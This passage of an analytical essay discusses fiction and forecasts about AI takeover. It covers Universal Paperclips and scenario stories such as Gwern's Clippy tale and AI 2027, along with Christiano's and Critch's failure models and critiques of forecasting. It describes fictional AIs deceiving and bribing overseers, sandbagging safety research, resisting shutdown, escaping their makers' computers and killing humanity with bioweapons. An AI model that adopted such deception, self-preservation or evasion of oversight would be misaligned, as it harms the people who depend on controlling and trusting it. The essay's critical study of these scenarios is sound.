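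No message reports that anyone has died. Schmalzer explains that the screen shows only what matters to the machine. Before the drones, humanity appears as a percentage called "Public Demand" and a stock of trust, because both limit production. Once the drones arrive, neither does, so both disappear. People are part of the six octillion grams of matter, but at 60 kilograms each, the 7.5 billion alive in 2017 would make up less than one part in ten trillion of it, too little to show in the figure on the screen.

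The game's code for adding a processor checks a variable called humanFlag. If it equals zero, the machine uses a gift from its own swarm of drones to add the processor, because no supervisors are left to trust it.

A film could hardly put its viewers in the machine's place this way. In 2019 the New Yorker reported that a young filmmaker, Alberto Roldán, was writing a script based on the game (quoted in a reader's comment on Jayson_Virissimo (2019), *The Unexpected Philosophical Depths of the Clicker Game Universal Paperclips*). Roldán said that the film had to have "characters who feel like it's their story", and he chose the supervisors who accept those multimillion-dollar gifts. He saw them as technology billionaires with little interest in questioning what had made them rich.

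### Copies with a different goal

After using up the Earth, the player takes the factories apart and puts the last stored energy into space probes. Each probe can copy itself and build its own drones and factories wherever it lands. The player must decide how much trust to give the probes, just as the supervisors once decided how much to give the machine. Probes with more trust work better, but more of them undergo "value drift" and abandon paperclips. The drifters, as the game calls them, then attack the loyal probes.

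One late-game screen in 50 Years of Text Games shows how much this can cost. The player had launched 2,385 probes, and these had multiplied into 77.6 octillion descendants:

| | Probes (octillions) | Share of all descendants |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to hazards | 8.8 | 11.3% |
| Lost to value drift | 5.9 | 7.6% |
| Lost in combat | 1.16 | 1.5% |
| Still working | 61.7 | 79.5% |

About 76 of every thousand copies had turned against the purpose the machine made them for. Drifters are the only enemy the probes fight, so combat losses also count as losses to drift, and including them raises the total to about 9 per cent. By this point the probes had explored less than a hundredth of one per cent of the universe. A player who trusted the probes less would see different shares but would also have weaker probes.

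So the machine has an alignment problem with its own copies. It builds probes to make paperclips, but some of them end up with another goal. This is much closer to Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story than to the factory version. He was already telling it that way in 2017, when he told Wired that an AI's makers "lose control of what goal it is carrying out". Lantz tells the factory version in the first half of his game and something like Yudkowsky's in the second, with an AI as the maker that loses control.

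A maximizer doesn't need every copy of itself to be faithful to its goal, though a superintelligence might be expected to guard that goal more carefully when it copies itself. It can accept a 7.6 per cent loss to rebellion if more independent probes produce enough extra paperclips to make up for it.

### The Emperor of Drift

Near the end, when almost all the matter is gone, the player receives messages from the "Emperor of Drift" in the list of projects, where the baldness cure once appeared. An essay in Vice calls this "the first intelligible voice of another sapient being" in the game. The Emperor says, "We speak to you from deep inside yourself", and admits that the drifters have lost. It points out that the machine has nothing left to do and offers it exile in a new world where it can "continue to live with meaning and purpose". In return, the drifters would keep what remains of this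 one. According to TV Tropes, the Emperor attributes the drift to contradictions inside the machine, left over from its human origins.

This makes it hard to maintain that the game has no minds in it. Fluent speech doesn't prove experience, as the aliens in *Blindsight* show, but the Emperor reads most naturally as someone who cares what happens next. The player's side also shows signs of feeling. Universal Paperclips Wiki's *Monument to the Driftwar Fallen* describes a late project that uses 50 nonillion paperclips to honour the probes lost in the war. A machine that built it out of grief would be rather different from the one in Bostrom's paper. However, the monument also yields 50,000 points of "honor", which the player can use to raise the limit on the probes' trust, so the machine has a practical reason to build it too.

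The game is still a story about pursuing a goal. Humanity disappears at the end of the first stage, long before anyone mentions meaning or purpose, and the machine that eliminates it has not awakened. If any machines in the game awaken, they are the drifters. As in *WALL-E*, the sympathetic machines are the ones with something like a self, but here the player wipes them out.

The player can accept the Emperor's offer and begin again in another universe, or in a simulated one, with a small bonus. The Vice essay treats accepting as a kind of wisdom, in which the machine recognizes that its goal is arbitrary and lets go of it. That seems too generous, because the machine goes straight back to making paperclips in the new universe. A maximizer should accept if paperclips count wherever they are, since it would trade the few it could make from its own body for a whole universe of them, and refuse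 if only the paperclips in this universe count. It can make either choice without recognizing that its goal is arbitrary.

A player who refuses has only the machine itself left as a source of matter. The player dismantles the probes first, then the drones, the factories, the processors and finally the memory, and each panel disappears from the screen in turn. The original button then returns, with enough wire for about a hundred more clicks. The final count is 30 septendecillion (3 × 10⁵⁵) paperclips. TV Tropes explains this as roughly the mass of the observable universe at one gram per paperclip.

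This ending illustrates Bostrom's point that a maximizer values its survival only as a means to its goal. The machine protects itself as long as that is useful, but once its own body is the last raw material left, it uses that too. Unlike HAL, it dismantles its own memory, which it does to make a few more paperclips.

### What the player feels

Lantz told GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips* that the game lets people experience being "a disembodied intelligence that is ruthlessly pursuing an arbitrary goal". He expanded on this in *Frank Lantz* (2018), a podcast interview for the start-up investor Y Combinator. He argued that the player is intelligent and has no prior interest in paperclips, yet within a few minutes is "completely and utterly entranced" by making the number go up, for no reason outside the game. Players therefore know from their own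 experience that an intelligent being can pursue a worthless goal, as the orthogonality thesis implies.

Wired's reporter had misspent his resources and could not get enough memory to release the HypnoDrones. He already knew what the drones would do, but he told Lantz about the problem and waited impatiently for instructions. Lantz explained how to add memory by typing a command into the browser. The reporter cheated and wrote, "I destroy the world."

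Universal Paperclips is an incomplete argument for the orthogonality thesis. The thesis concerns final goals, the ones an agent pursues for their own sake, whereas players want paperclips because the game is enjoyable, and they can close the tab. They are more like the people whom aliens pay to make paperclips in Arbital's example, except that Lantz offers them fun instead of payment. The game shows vividly that a clever mind can put all its skill into a silly end. It does not show that a mind could do so with no reward at all, and for that a player has to rely on the philosophers' arguments.

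A second difficulty is that players feel compulsion. Lantz says clicker games put people in touch with "the raw, goal-seeking id", which is the sort of inner urge that Bostrom wanted to keep out of the argument. The story gives the machine no inner life, but the human playing its part has one, so a player could easily come away believing that a paperclip maximizer acts from compulsion, as an addict does.

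Schmalzer's analysis helps explain why the game is so absorbing. He separates a game's "system", meaning its rules and calculations, from its "guise", the fictional world laid over them. The guise of *Super Mario Bros.* hides the computer behind a plumber and turtles. In *Universal Paperclips* the computer is the guise, so nothing distracts the player from the numbers. Even the welcome message begins with the ">" sign that old operating systems used when waiting for a command, although the player can't type one. The machine also depends less and less on the player as the game goes on. Schmalzer compares the experience to what slot-machine gamblers call the "machine zone", a trance in which they lose track of their worries and their bodies and can no longer tell who is in control.

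He doesn't claim that players learn what it is like to be a computer. The game has buttons and English words because the player is human. A computer has no use for them, and they separate the player from the process they represent. This seems right, and it limits what the game can teach about a machine's inner life, if it has one. It limits the lesson about goals less, because the player and the machine have the same reasons for buying another factory.

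Yudkowsky, who spent some hours playing an early version, praised the game in Wired mainly for the AI's strategy. The AI is smart, he said, and doesn't release the HypnoDrones it builds until it is ready, so there is no "long, drawn-out fight with the humans". He also thought it important for people to understand something so unlike themselves. If the planet ends up with a tombstone, he said, the inscription may read in part "they didn't really understand what it's like to be a paperclip maximizer".

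Players deserve less credit for the strategy than this suggests. Lantz forces them to be patient, because the button that releases the drones doesn't work until the machine has enough trust. But players do learn that helping people and preparing to overpower them can consist of the same actions in the same order, and that from the machine's side there may be no moment when one turns into the other.

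### A satire of business, or of games

Many critics saw a different target, the economic system. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay for the digital art organization Rhizome, calls the paperclip thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation" and criticizes Bostrom for never extending his worries about the race to build AI to the economic system behind that race. Another critic, quoted in 50 Years of Text Games, thinks financial markets are already the runaway intelligence in the story and are swallowing the planet "under the logic of profit".

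The first stage strongly supports this reading. The machine advertises, speculates, buys out its competitors and bribes the people who are meant to supervise it, all of which companies have done without AI. The later stages support it less, because the machine abandons money as soon as it can get wire without paying. A company would be very unlikely to give up revenue, customers and shareholders to make more of its product. Rhizome describes the start of this change, saying that players must retrain themselves to maximize paperclips instead of wealth.

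The economic and AI readings are compatible. Wiener's bottle factory was a business with a badly chosen target, and the Vice essay ends by listing markets, governments and the media as systems that people build for one purpose but that come to serve another. A player who sees only capitalism in the game still understands that a process can do great harm without malice.

The other rival reading is that the game satirizes games. Clickers began partly as a joke. In 2010 the designer Ian Bogost made *Cow Clicker* to mock Facebook games that kept people coming back to do trivial tasks. Players got a cow, which they could click once every six hours. Within a few months more than 50,000 people were playing, many of them without irony. When Lantz, a friend of Bogost's, told him how to make the game more fun, Bogost answered, "no, that's the point, Frank."

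Pacific Standard's *Clicker Games, Capitalism, and the End of Work* counts *Universal Paperclips* among the games that only exploit a "compulsion loop", without the problem-solving that makes other games a pleasure. Lantz could reply that his game is free, has no extra purchases and has an end, although he advertised the paid mobile version with the line "You won't be able to stop." He said he wanted players to fall under the game's spell, then lean back and wonder what else in their lives is like this, a question that is at least as much about checking Twitter as about AI.

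### Can a player miss the point?

A player can finish the game while misunderstanding much of it. The reviewer in How-To Geek's *A Clicker Game About Paperclips Changed How I Think About Gaming* reached the end in about six hours and chose to turn the machine itself into paperclips. He thought the HypnoDrones were a form of advertising and that the human economy carried on after them, devoted to buying paperclips. He thought the drifters were a competing AI from elsewhere, perhaps one making staples. He therefore missed both the takeover and the machine's trouble with its own copies.

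Yet he understood the main idea. He compared the machine to the broomsticks in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* and wrote that Bostrom's AI acts without malice. But the lesson he drew was about how much a game designer can do with very simple tools. A reviewer for Vice's technology site, Motherboard, enjoyed the game but admitted he couldn't tell what Lantz was trying to say with it.

These writers are paid to find something to say about a game, so ordinary players may well notice less. When Y Combinator's interviewer asked whether the average player takes away the lesson, Lantz answered, "Maybe I'm painting a picture of something that's not really happening." He said he wanted players to take it away.

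The lesson about AI in *Universal Paperclips* depends on the words around the numbers, such as "trust", "HypnoDrones" and "value drift". *Cookie Clicker*, released four years earlier, offers a rough test of how much the mechanics can teach without that theme. Its players also devote themselves to a meaningless number, and one reviewer boasted of making about a billion cookies every four seconds, but this absorption did not convey the orthogonality thesis. Players of *Universal Paperclips* who skim the words, as people do when hurrying towards the next upgrade, miss the lesson too.

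### Playing the company instead

*Making and Meeting Moloch*, an essay by the designer of another game with systems for research and alignment, states that "The mechanics are the message", meaning that players should learn the moral through what they do. By this standard, *Universal Paperclips* teaches little about how such a machine comes to exist, because the player never decides whether to build it, how fast, or with what safeguards. The supervisors make those decisions out of the player's view, and they seem to make them badly.

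Other games give the player those decisions. *A browser game about AI safety* presents a clicker that Nick made for a Future of Life Institute contest, in which the player runs a small AI laboratory and soon faces a rival. The danger in such a game comes from competition. A player may know that a system is unsafe and release it anyway, for fear that the rival will release one first. The paperclip machine's only competitors are in the paperclip trade, and it buys them out.

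In the role-play exercise Intelligence Rising, a roomful of people act out this competition. Teams play governments and technology companies, choose what to research and how much to spend on safety, and negotiate with each other while a facilitator works out the consequences. The organisers, including the researchers Shahar Avin and Ross Gruetzemacher, have published observations from 43 games they ran over four years. They report that races between teams made the imagined world less stable, that avoiding catastrophe usually took cooperation between countries, and that the interests of companies and governments were hard to reconcile.

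These are the facilitators' impressions of how people behaved during the game. They don't measure whether the game changed anyone's view of AI, and people who spend several hours on such an exercise were probably already interested in the subject. The designers also wrote the rules that make racing dangerous, so the games are better evidence of how people act once they accept that racing is dangerous than of whether it is.

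The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting organization, runs a similar tabletop exercise based on *AI 2027*, its month-by-month story of how superintelligence might arrive. Participants play people such as the American president and the head of the leading AI company. The organisers have mostly described what the participants contributed to the story. About 25 of these exercises, along with comments from more than a hundred people, helped shape it before its publication in April 2025. One participant usually plays the AI systems and, unlike the player of *Universal Paperclips*, has to contend with other participants who know what a misaligned machine might try.

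## How do AI researchers write a takeover as fiction?

Several AI researchers have tried to write the story that Glynn asked about, in which the machine has no malice and hardly notices people. Most of their stories are scenario fiction, which presents a plausible future step by step, with dates.

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, published *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The title is a joke about Clippy, the paperclip-shaped helper in old versions of Microsoft Office. The story starts with a routine experiment at a technology company, and its headings run from "1 Second" to "1 Century". *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (Clymer, 2025) follows a system called U3 from its training to the end of human control. Clymer is a safety researcher at Redwood Research, according to *Blueprint for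 AI Armageddon*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast in which an AI voice reads the story aloud.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote *AI 2027* (2025), the story behind the tabletop exercise, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their text. Yudkowsky and Soares put a story in the middle of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which an invented company called Galvanic trains an AI called Sable.

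### A goal nobody asked for

In each of these stories, the makers try to train a useful system and end up with one whose goals they didn't choose, rather than one ordered to make paperclips. This is Yudkowsky's version of the paperclip story, which rarely appears in films and magazines.

Gwern's machine, HQU, learns by collecting rewards on a huge range of tasks. It comes to model itself as an agent in a world, and its reward as software running on computers like its own. It then reads an old web page about an AI called Clippy, which behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. HQU notices that its own history looks just like Clippy's. It puts the chance that it is Clippy at only one in 100,000, but Clippy could seize the computers and set its own reward as high as it liked. If that were worth a million ordinary rewards, even this small chance would be worth ten. So HQU begins to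 act slightly more like Clippy, and then counts its own behaviour as evidence that it is Clippy. Because "the reward is the reward," as Gwern writes, HQU continues even though it knows that its makers would call this cheating.

The process in *AI 2027* is slower and depends less on a coincidence. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, trains a series of models called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, each of which helps build the next. OpenBrain lists the goals and rules they should follow in a document called the Spec. But most of the training rewards success at hard tasks, and the company cannot tell an honest answer from one that only looks honest, except on a narrow range of questions it can check.

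In the scenario, a means can turn into an end. A model learns early that gathering information, acquiring resources and impressing people help with nearly every task. At first it does these things in order to be a helpful assistant. Working out that connection each time takes effort and sometimes gets in the way, so training gradually removes this reasoning, and the habits remain as goals in their own right. Bostrom's argument assumes a machine that keeps calculating what serves its final goal, whereas this model seeks resources without making that calculation.

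By September 2027, Agent-4 has a jumble of drives: to keep doing AI research, grow in knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. It cares what people want about as much as most people care what insects want.

Clymer's U3 also picks up its goals during training, over repeated rounds of self-improvement, and hides them by acting cooperative. Sable's preferences are a by-product of learning to solve hard problems. It realizes that more training would change them, which gives it a reason to act before Galvanic's engineers do anything to threaten it.

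### How the machine gains power

The takeover in Gwern's story lasts about a week. HQU, which now thinks of itself as Clippy, copies itself out of the company's computers, steals money, and rents computing power to become more capable. When researchers start to investigate, it keeps them busy by faking offensive posts in their names. After a week, it accounts for nine-tenths of all the computing ever used for the largest AI systems.

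Clippy doesn't know whether anybody has noticed its escape. A patient approach over years would be safer if nobody has, but lying low would be fatal if the company is already hunting for it, since there is only one copy. Clippy rushes because it assumes that whoever was training it kept careful watch, when in fact nobody was watching.

*AI 2027* treats an escape by its AI system Agent-4 as possible, but Agent-4 never attempts one. From the AI's point of view, the risk of discovery outweighs the benefit, because a system that looks helpful will get the job of designing its successor. In the "race" ending, it builds Agent-5 around a single goal, to make the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 becomes the best adviser that officials have ever had. During 2028 it persuades the American military that China is building terrifying weapons, while its Chinese counterpart makes the same argument about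 the United States in Beijing, and both countries set up special zones for robot factories. The next year they sign a peace treaty and replace both AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the two it replaced. In the middle of 2030, when the remaining people have become an obstacle to its building work, Consensus-1 kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

For most of this time the AI cures diseases, ends poverty and follows the rules, much as the player does in the first stage of *Universal Paperclips*. In both stories, the people being helped have trouble telling whether the AI is being generous or preparing to take over.

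U3 combines the two methods. It takes secret control of its maker's computers while doing the company's research, helps cause a war between the United States and China, and then releases pathogens. Unlike the others, it leaves some people alive, in confinement. Sable escapes early but finds it still needs human workers, so it engineers a disease that causes cancers. The sick depend on treatments that only an AI can design, and governments hand over computers and robots to replace the workers they have lost.

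All the writers have to explain how a machine that needs electricity keeps it on after killing the people who run the power stations, a problem that a film can ignore. Gwern uses swarms of tiny machines, which is the least convincing part of his story. *AI 2027* has a robot economy that produces a million robots a month by the end of 2028, which it compares to the conversion of car factories during the Second World War. Sable gets people to build their own replacements.

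### Why nobody stops it

In Gwern's story, a researcher starts an experiment, goes out to the bars of San Francisco and then goes to bed. An international agreement requires companies to report training runs above 50,000 petaflop-days (a petaflop-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion calculations a second). His run is well below that, so he also avoids a month's notice and an ethics board. A government laboratory has a much better guarded AI, LevAIthan, in which humans check the messages between many weaker parts. LevAIthan works out what is going on and tells the managers in a report to "push the big red button now, you monkeys". The managers don't have the authority to do that, but they can rule out a false alarm, so they run the whole analysis again. Clippy destroys the laboratory's computer before it finishes.

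In *AI 2027*, people find evidence against the AI, Agent-4. Another AI, Agent-3, discovers that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research when someone adds random noise to their workings, which suggests that they had been using part of their ability to do the work badly. The safety team writes a memo, and a whistleblower leaks it to the *New York Times*. A committee of company leaders and officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Because the evidence is circumstantial and the Chinese company DeepCent is two months behind, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on.

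In the "slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down instead of 6–4 to continue, so two changed votes separate survival from extinction. The staff cut the link between the memories of Agent-4's copies and question older copies separately. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, so they contradict each other. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which speeds up research 20 times, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but it reasons in readable English, and the company learns enough from that reasoning to train a better successor.

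The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is meant to be the hopeful one, but it is still grim. The Chinese AI secretly betrays its own government. Between ten and twenty American executives and officials control the most powerful AIs in the world, and *AI 2027* leaves open whether they ever give up that power. The team wrote the race ending first, as the course of events they found most plausible, and added the slowdown ending because they wanted a more hopeful one. *AI 2027* says that the slowdown ending makes optimistic assumptions about the technical problem of alignment, and it recommends neither ending.

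Galvanic's staff never see Sable's plan, because Sable doesn't think in words. U3's colleagues worry that they can't follow its thoughts, but the company ignores them because it fears its rivals. Agent-4's overseers can't follow its thinking either, and *AI 2027* explains why. Current chatbots reason by writing notes to themselves. If a model chooses each piece of text from about 100,000 possibilities, the piece carries log₂(100,000), or 16.6, bits of information. A model that could pass its internal lists of numbers straight back to itself might convey more than a thousand times as much at each step, but nobody could read the result. *AI 2027* concedes that if the AIs that automate research still reason in honest English, the wrong goals would be much easier to spot and the story more hopeful.

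### Catastrophe without a villain

In "What failure looks like" (2019), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI catastrophe would probably not follow the standard plot, in which a powerful, malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly overpowers humanity.

His alternative has two parts. In the first, which Christiano called "going out with a whimper", AI makes people much better at achieving whatever they can measure. Reducing reported crimes is easier than preventing crime, and persuading someone is easier than helping them find out what is true. As AI systems take over more of the economy and government, the measured goals diverge from the real ones. People may sense that something is going wrong, but every figure they have is improving, and they gradually lose the ability to change course.

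The second part describes the sudden failure, or "bang". Some systems will happen to learn that gaining influence helps them score well, and training will favour them because it does. They behave until some shock, perhaps a war or a natural disaster, makes good behaviour less useful to them. Many then fail at once, though even here no single machine has a plan for the world. Society depends on them too much to switch them off.

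"What Multipolar Failure Looks Like" (2021), by Andrew Critch of the University of California, Berkeley, has even less of a villain. In it, companies buy software that can do a manager's job. Those that use it outcompete those that keep people in charge, so in time whole firms run without human staff and trade mostly with each other. Critch calls the result a "production web". People eventually realize that it isn't serving them, but by then its factories are everywhere and well defended, and people depend on them for things they need. The companies go on using up farmland, drinking water and finally oxygen, which people need but machines don't.

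If a hero destroyed any one of these companies, another would take over its business. No machine in the story has to disobey. The story resembles Wiener's example of the bottle factory, but the failure affects a whole economy, and nobody is left who could learn from it as the bankrupt factory owner could.

In the discussion under Critch's post, Christiano objected that owners whose AI systems really served them would learn from those systems that they were going to suffocate, and could ask for help in avoiding it. This is a good objection to the last stage of the story, but it has less force against the earlier stages, since people often stay in a race they know is bad for them because the others do.

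### Do these texts keep minds out?

At the turning point of Gwern's story, HQU gains a model of itself, which Yudkowsky and Soares expect in any very capable system, with or without experience. Gwern's wording, "HQU now has an I," makes this look very like an awakening. Near the end, when the killing has begun, the narrator insists that the machine isn't really conscious and doesn't really think, and that it only fake-plans, fake-learns and takes fake actions. The passage closes, "(The deaths, however, are real.)" Gwern is mocking readers who find such distinctions comforting, because the plot is the same even if all of them hold. Whether the plot would change is the third of the questions for placing a story.

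In its early chapters, *AI 2027* is careful to put quotation marks around words such as "drives" and "learns". It says tests show that Agent-2 could survive on its own if it escaped, but not whether it would "want" to. By the autumn chapters, most of the quotation marks are gone. *AI 2027* says, "at the risk of anthropomorphizing", that Agent-4 likes succeeding at tasks and treats everything else as an annoying constraint. It compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who obeys regulations only as far as he must and fantasizes about the day someone abolishes them.

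They do this because nobody can explain a trained system's behaviour by reading its code. Researchers have to watch what the system does, guess at beliefs and goals that would account for it, and use the guess to predict what it will do next. The authors call this "something like psychology". Yudkowsky and Soares similarly use "want" to describe how a system behaves.

This seems a reasonable way to talk. A writer could replace "Agent-4 deceives the committee" with a sentence about outputs that raise the committee's estimate of its reliability, but that would be harder to read and no more accurate. *AI 2027* also uses this vocabulary to distinguish a single copy of Agent-4 from the collective. A single copy doesn't mind being switched off, since that happens all the time in ordinary research, but the collective tries to preserve itself, for the same reasons that a company or a government department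 does.

But these words also suggest feelings. An executive who fantasizes has an inner life. Clippy's copies "wake up", and its successors pity the older model for its stupidity. Agent-5 is lovable and wise. Experience causes nothing in these plots, but the AIs are written as characters, and a hurried reader could easily take Agent-4 for a resentful prisoner. The columnist Ross Douthat, interviewing Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), asked in his opening when Skynet would be fully operational. He was presumably joking, but he expected his audience to know the comparison.

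Christiano and Critch mostly avoid the difficulty because a statistic or a production web is hard to mistake for a person, but nobody has based a thriller on either scenario.

### The price of detail

Each event a writer adds makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. Suppose a takeover takes ten steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the ones before it have happened. The chance of all ten is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. At 90 per cent a step, it would be about 35 per cent. A reader who finds every step likely may well think the whole story is likely too.

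The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that experts make this mistake too. In 1982 they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, although any future with both events also includes the break. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

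Yudkowsky, who helped to write the story of Sable in 2025, had earlier warned against using stories as evidence. In "The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence" (2007), he complained that people who heard him talk about AI would bring up *The Terminator* or *The Matrix* as though these were historical cases. A writer had made up the events in those films to suit a plot, and a writer has to settle many details that an honest forecaster would leave open.

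He and Soares offer Sable as an illustration and say that a real takeover would not go like that. They distinguish hard predictions from easy ones. Anyone can predict that an ice cube will melt in hot water, even though nobody can say where each molecule will go, and that a chess champion will beat a beginner, even though nobody can predict the champion's moves. Sable's story is one possible path, and they argue that nearly all the paths lead to the same outcome.

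Having several possible routes to a takeover raises the overall probability. Five independent routes, each with about an 11 per cent chance, would give about a 43 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. Real routes do depend on each other, though. All four stories require an AI with goals its makers didn't intend and enough ability to defeat everyone who tries to stop it. A reader who gives that combination a 10 per cent chance cannot give a takeover by these routes a higher one, however many endings the writers supply. The ice cube comparison is persuasive only to someone who already accepts that such an AI will exist.

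Yudkowsky has also described an opposite error, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy: dividing a story into enough steps can make almost anything look impossible. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him about an even chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2 per cent. But a candidate who has survived four stages is stronger than he looked at the start, so Silver should have given him higher chances at the later ones. Likewise, an AI that has fooled its makers for a year has shown that it is good at fooling them.

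Both replies defend the general conclusion, but neither makes any one story likely. *AI 2027* acknowledges that its story is one of many possible futures, and gives two reasons for telling it in detail. Simply asserting that a superintelligence would find some way to win would not have revealed where the difficulties lay, and nobody could have checked the claim later.

They now apply the same method to their own proposals. Lawfare's introduction to a podcast interview with Kokotajlo calls this "scenario scrutiny". The idea is that anyone who recommends a policy should be able to tell the story of how it would work in practice. Their second large scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, came out in July 2026. In Rodriguez and Cox's summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious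 decade of safety work. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the scenario's recommendation of a "verified slowdown" and Kokotajlo's view that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained system. A critic can point to the month in which such a deal would break down, which is harder with a list of principles.

### Science fiction or forecast?

Many critics dismissed *AI 2027* as science fiction. Ali Farhadi, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told the *New York Times* that it didn't seem to be grounded in scientific evidence. *AI 2027* anticipates this criticism in its story, where officials are slow to take superintelligence seriously, partly because it sounds like science fiction. This defence is neat but weak, because it could be used for any prediction.

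The physicist and blogger titotal made a more damaging criticism in June 2025, after examining the model behind the dates. One of its growth curves reached infinity within a few years almost regardless of how capable AI was at the start, and a graph the authors had published did not match the model. They have since replaced the graph and acknowledged the mistake.

Because the story is dated, anyone can compare it with events. *AI 2027 tracker one year of predictions vs reality* describes an independent website that gives every prediction its own page, with evidence for and against. The authors did their own marking in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), which includes these results:

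| Claim in *AI 2027* | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading American company's lead over the others, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

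Overall, they judged that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. The last row matters most to the plot. OpenBrain's committee votes to carry on because a rival is two months behind, and in reality several companies were closer than that.

The authors have repeatedly moved their dates, both later and earlier. When they published, 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts, but their middle estimates were somewhat later. By January 2026, they expected AI to code on its own in the early 2030s and superintelligence to arrive in 2034, according to Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Then progress in programming surprised them. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast when a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI to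 write software. In April, Kokotajlo moved his middle estimate for that point from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace, and Kokotajlo moved his estimate again, to November 2027.

The largest change came in November, when METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and that AI probably accounted for most of the difference. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) use this estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to calculate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. All of them now expect that,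 unless companies deliberately slow down, there will probably be an AI researcher in 2027 that a company would choose over the best human team in the world. Their estimates of the chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent.

Their view is no longer unusual. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that had studied the original model and found the scenario far-fetched, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's predictions looked "scarily close" to reality. On 19 November, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, an article for the military news site Defense One, that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the next year.

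The charge of science fiction is therefore weaker now as a complaint about speed, but the exact dates still deserve little trust. In August, Lifland gave an 80% chance that programming would be automated between June 2027 and October 2070. METR's figure is an estimate for one company, and METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

None of this has tested the takeover. The claims that people can check so far concern benchmarks, money and the pace of research, while Agent-4 does not begin to scheme until September 2027. The real world could match the story until then and still produce an Agent-4 that obeys. The researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance of AI that surpasses all human experts before 2029 at around 20 per cent, while Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50. But when the two debated in late November, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we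 should do next*, found that they agreed on more than he had expected. One remaining disagreement was over how well such systems would treat people, and how much it matters that today's systems mostly seem rather nice.

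## What did the Future of Life Institute's contests ask for, and what did they get?

*AI 2027* and the other takeover stories came from people who knew a great deal about AI before they tried fiction. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on AI and other large-scale risks, instead offered prize money to anyone, of any age and in any country, who could put its subject into a story, a film or a game.

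Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures program, complains in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". She says people who try to imagine a powerful AI tend to think of a machine with a "Machiavellian soul", although real systems "have no malevolence, no human intent to them whatsoever".

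One complaint about the Terminator is that it gives people the wrong idea of why a machine might be dangerous. The other is that it makes the future look hopeless. A story could correct one of these problems but not the other. *SOMA* has no malice in it but is very bleak, while a cheerful story may be full of conscious robots. The institute's first contest addressed the hopelessness, and only the later ones addressed the wrong idea of the danger.

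The Terminator is also a slightly poor choice of target, because the magazine's description of it as a robot "driven only by ruthless logic" would fit a paperclip maximizer quite well.

### Worlds in which it went well

In 2022, the Future of Life Institute ran a *Worldbuilding competition*, with up to $100,000 in total prizes, for depictions of futures that people would want to live in. The rules set every world in 2045, when artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, has existed for at least five years. The United States, the European Union and China keep an uneasy balance of power, there have been no major wars or other global catastrophes, and the world is not dystopian. Entrants had to make their worlds plausible and consistent, but they did not have to choose the most probable future.

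A catastrophe story would therefore have broken the rules, and none of the entries belongs with the works in the earlier sections. They do resemble scenario fiction in form. Each team submitted a timeline from 2022 to 2045 with two events and one statistic for every year, two short stories each following one person through a day, answers to a set of questions, and a piece of art, music or video. The judges chose 20 finalists from 144 teams, which had 352 members from 44 countries.

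Entrants still had to address catastrophe, by explaining how their world had avoided it. *Timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), a blog post by one of the entrants, reproduces the first question, which notes that "humans are still alive!" and asks how the world has kept its AGI safe and controlled. Entrants had 250 words to solve a problem that researchers have failed to solve in two decades. This entrant proposed a global safety project built around a set of principles from a book published in 2021. That is understandable, since the rules required success, but a reader learns more from these worlds about what people hope for than about how to achieve it.

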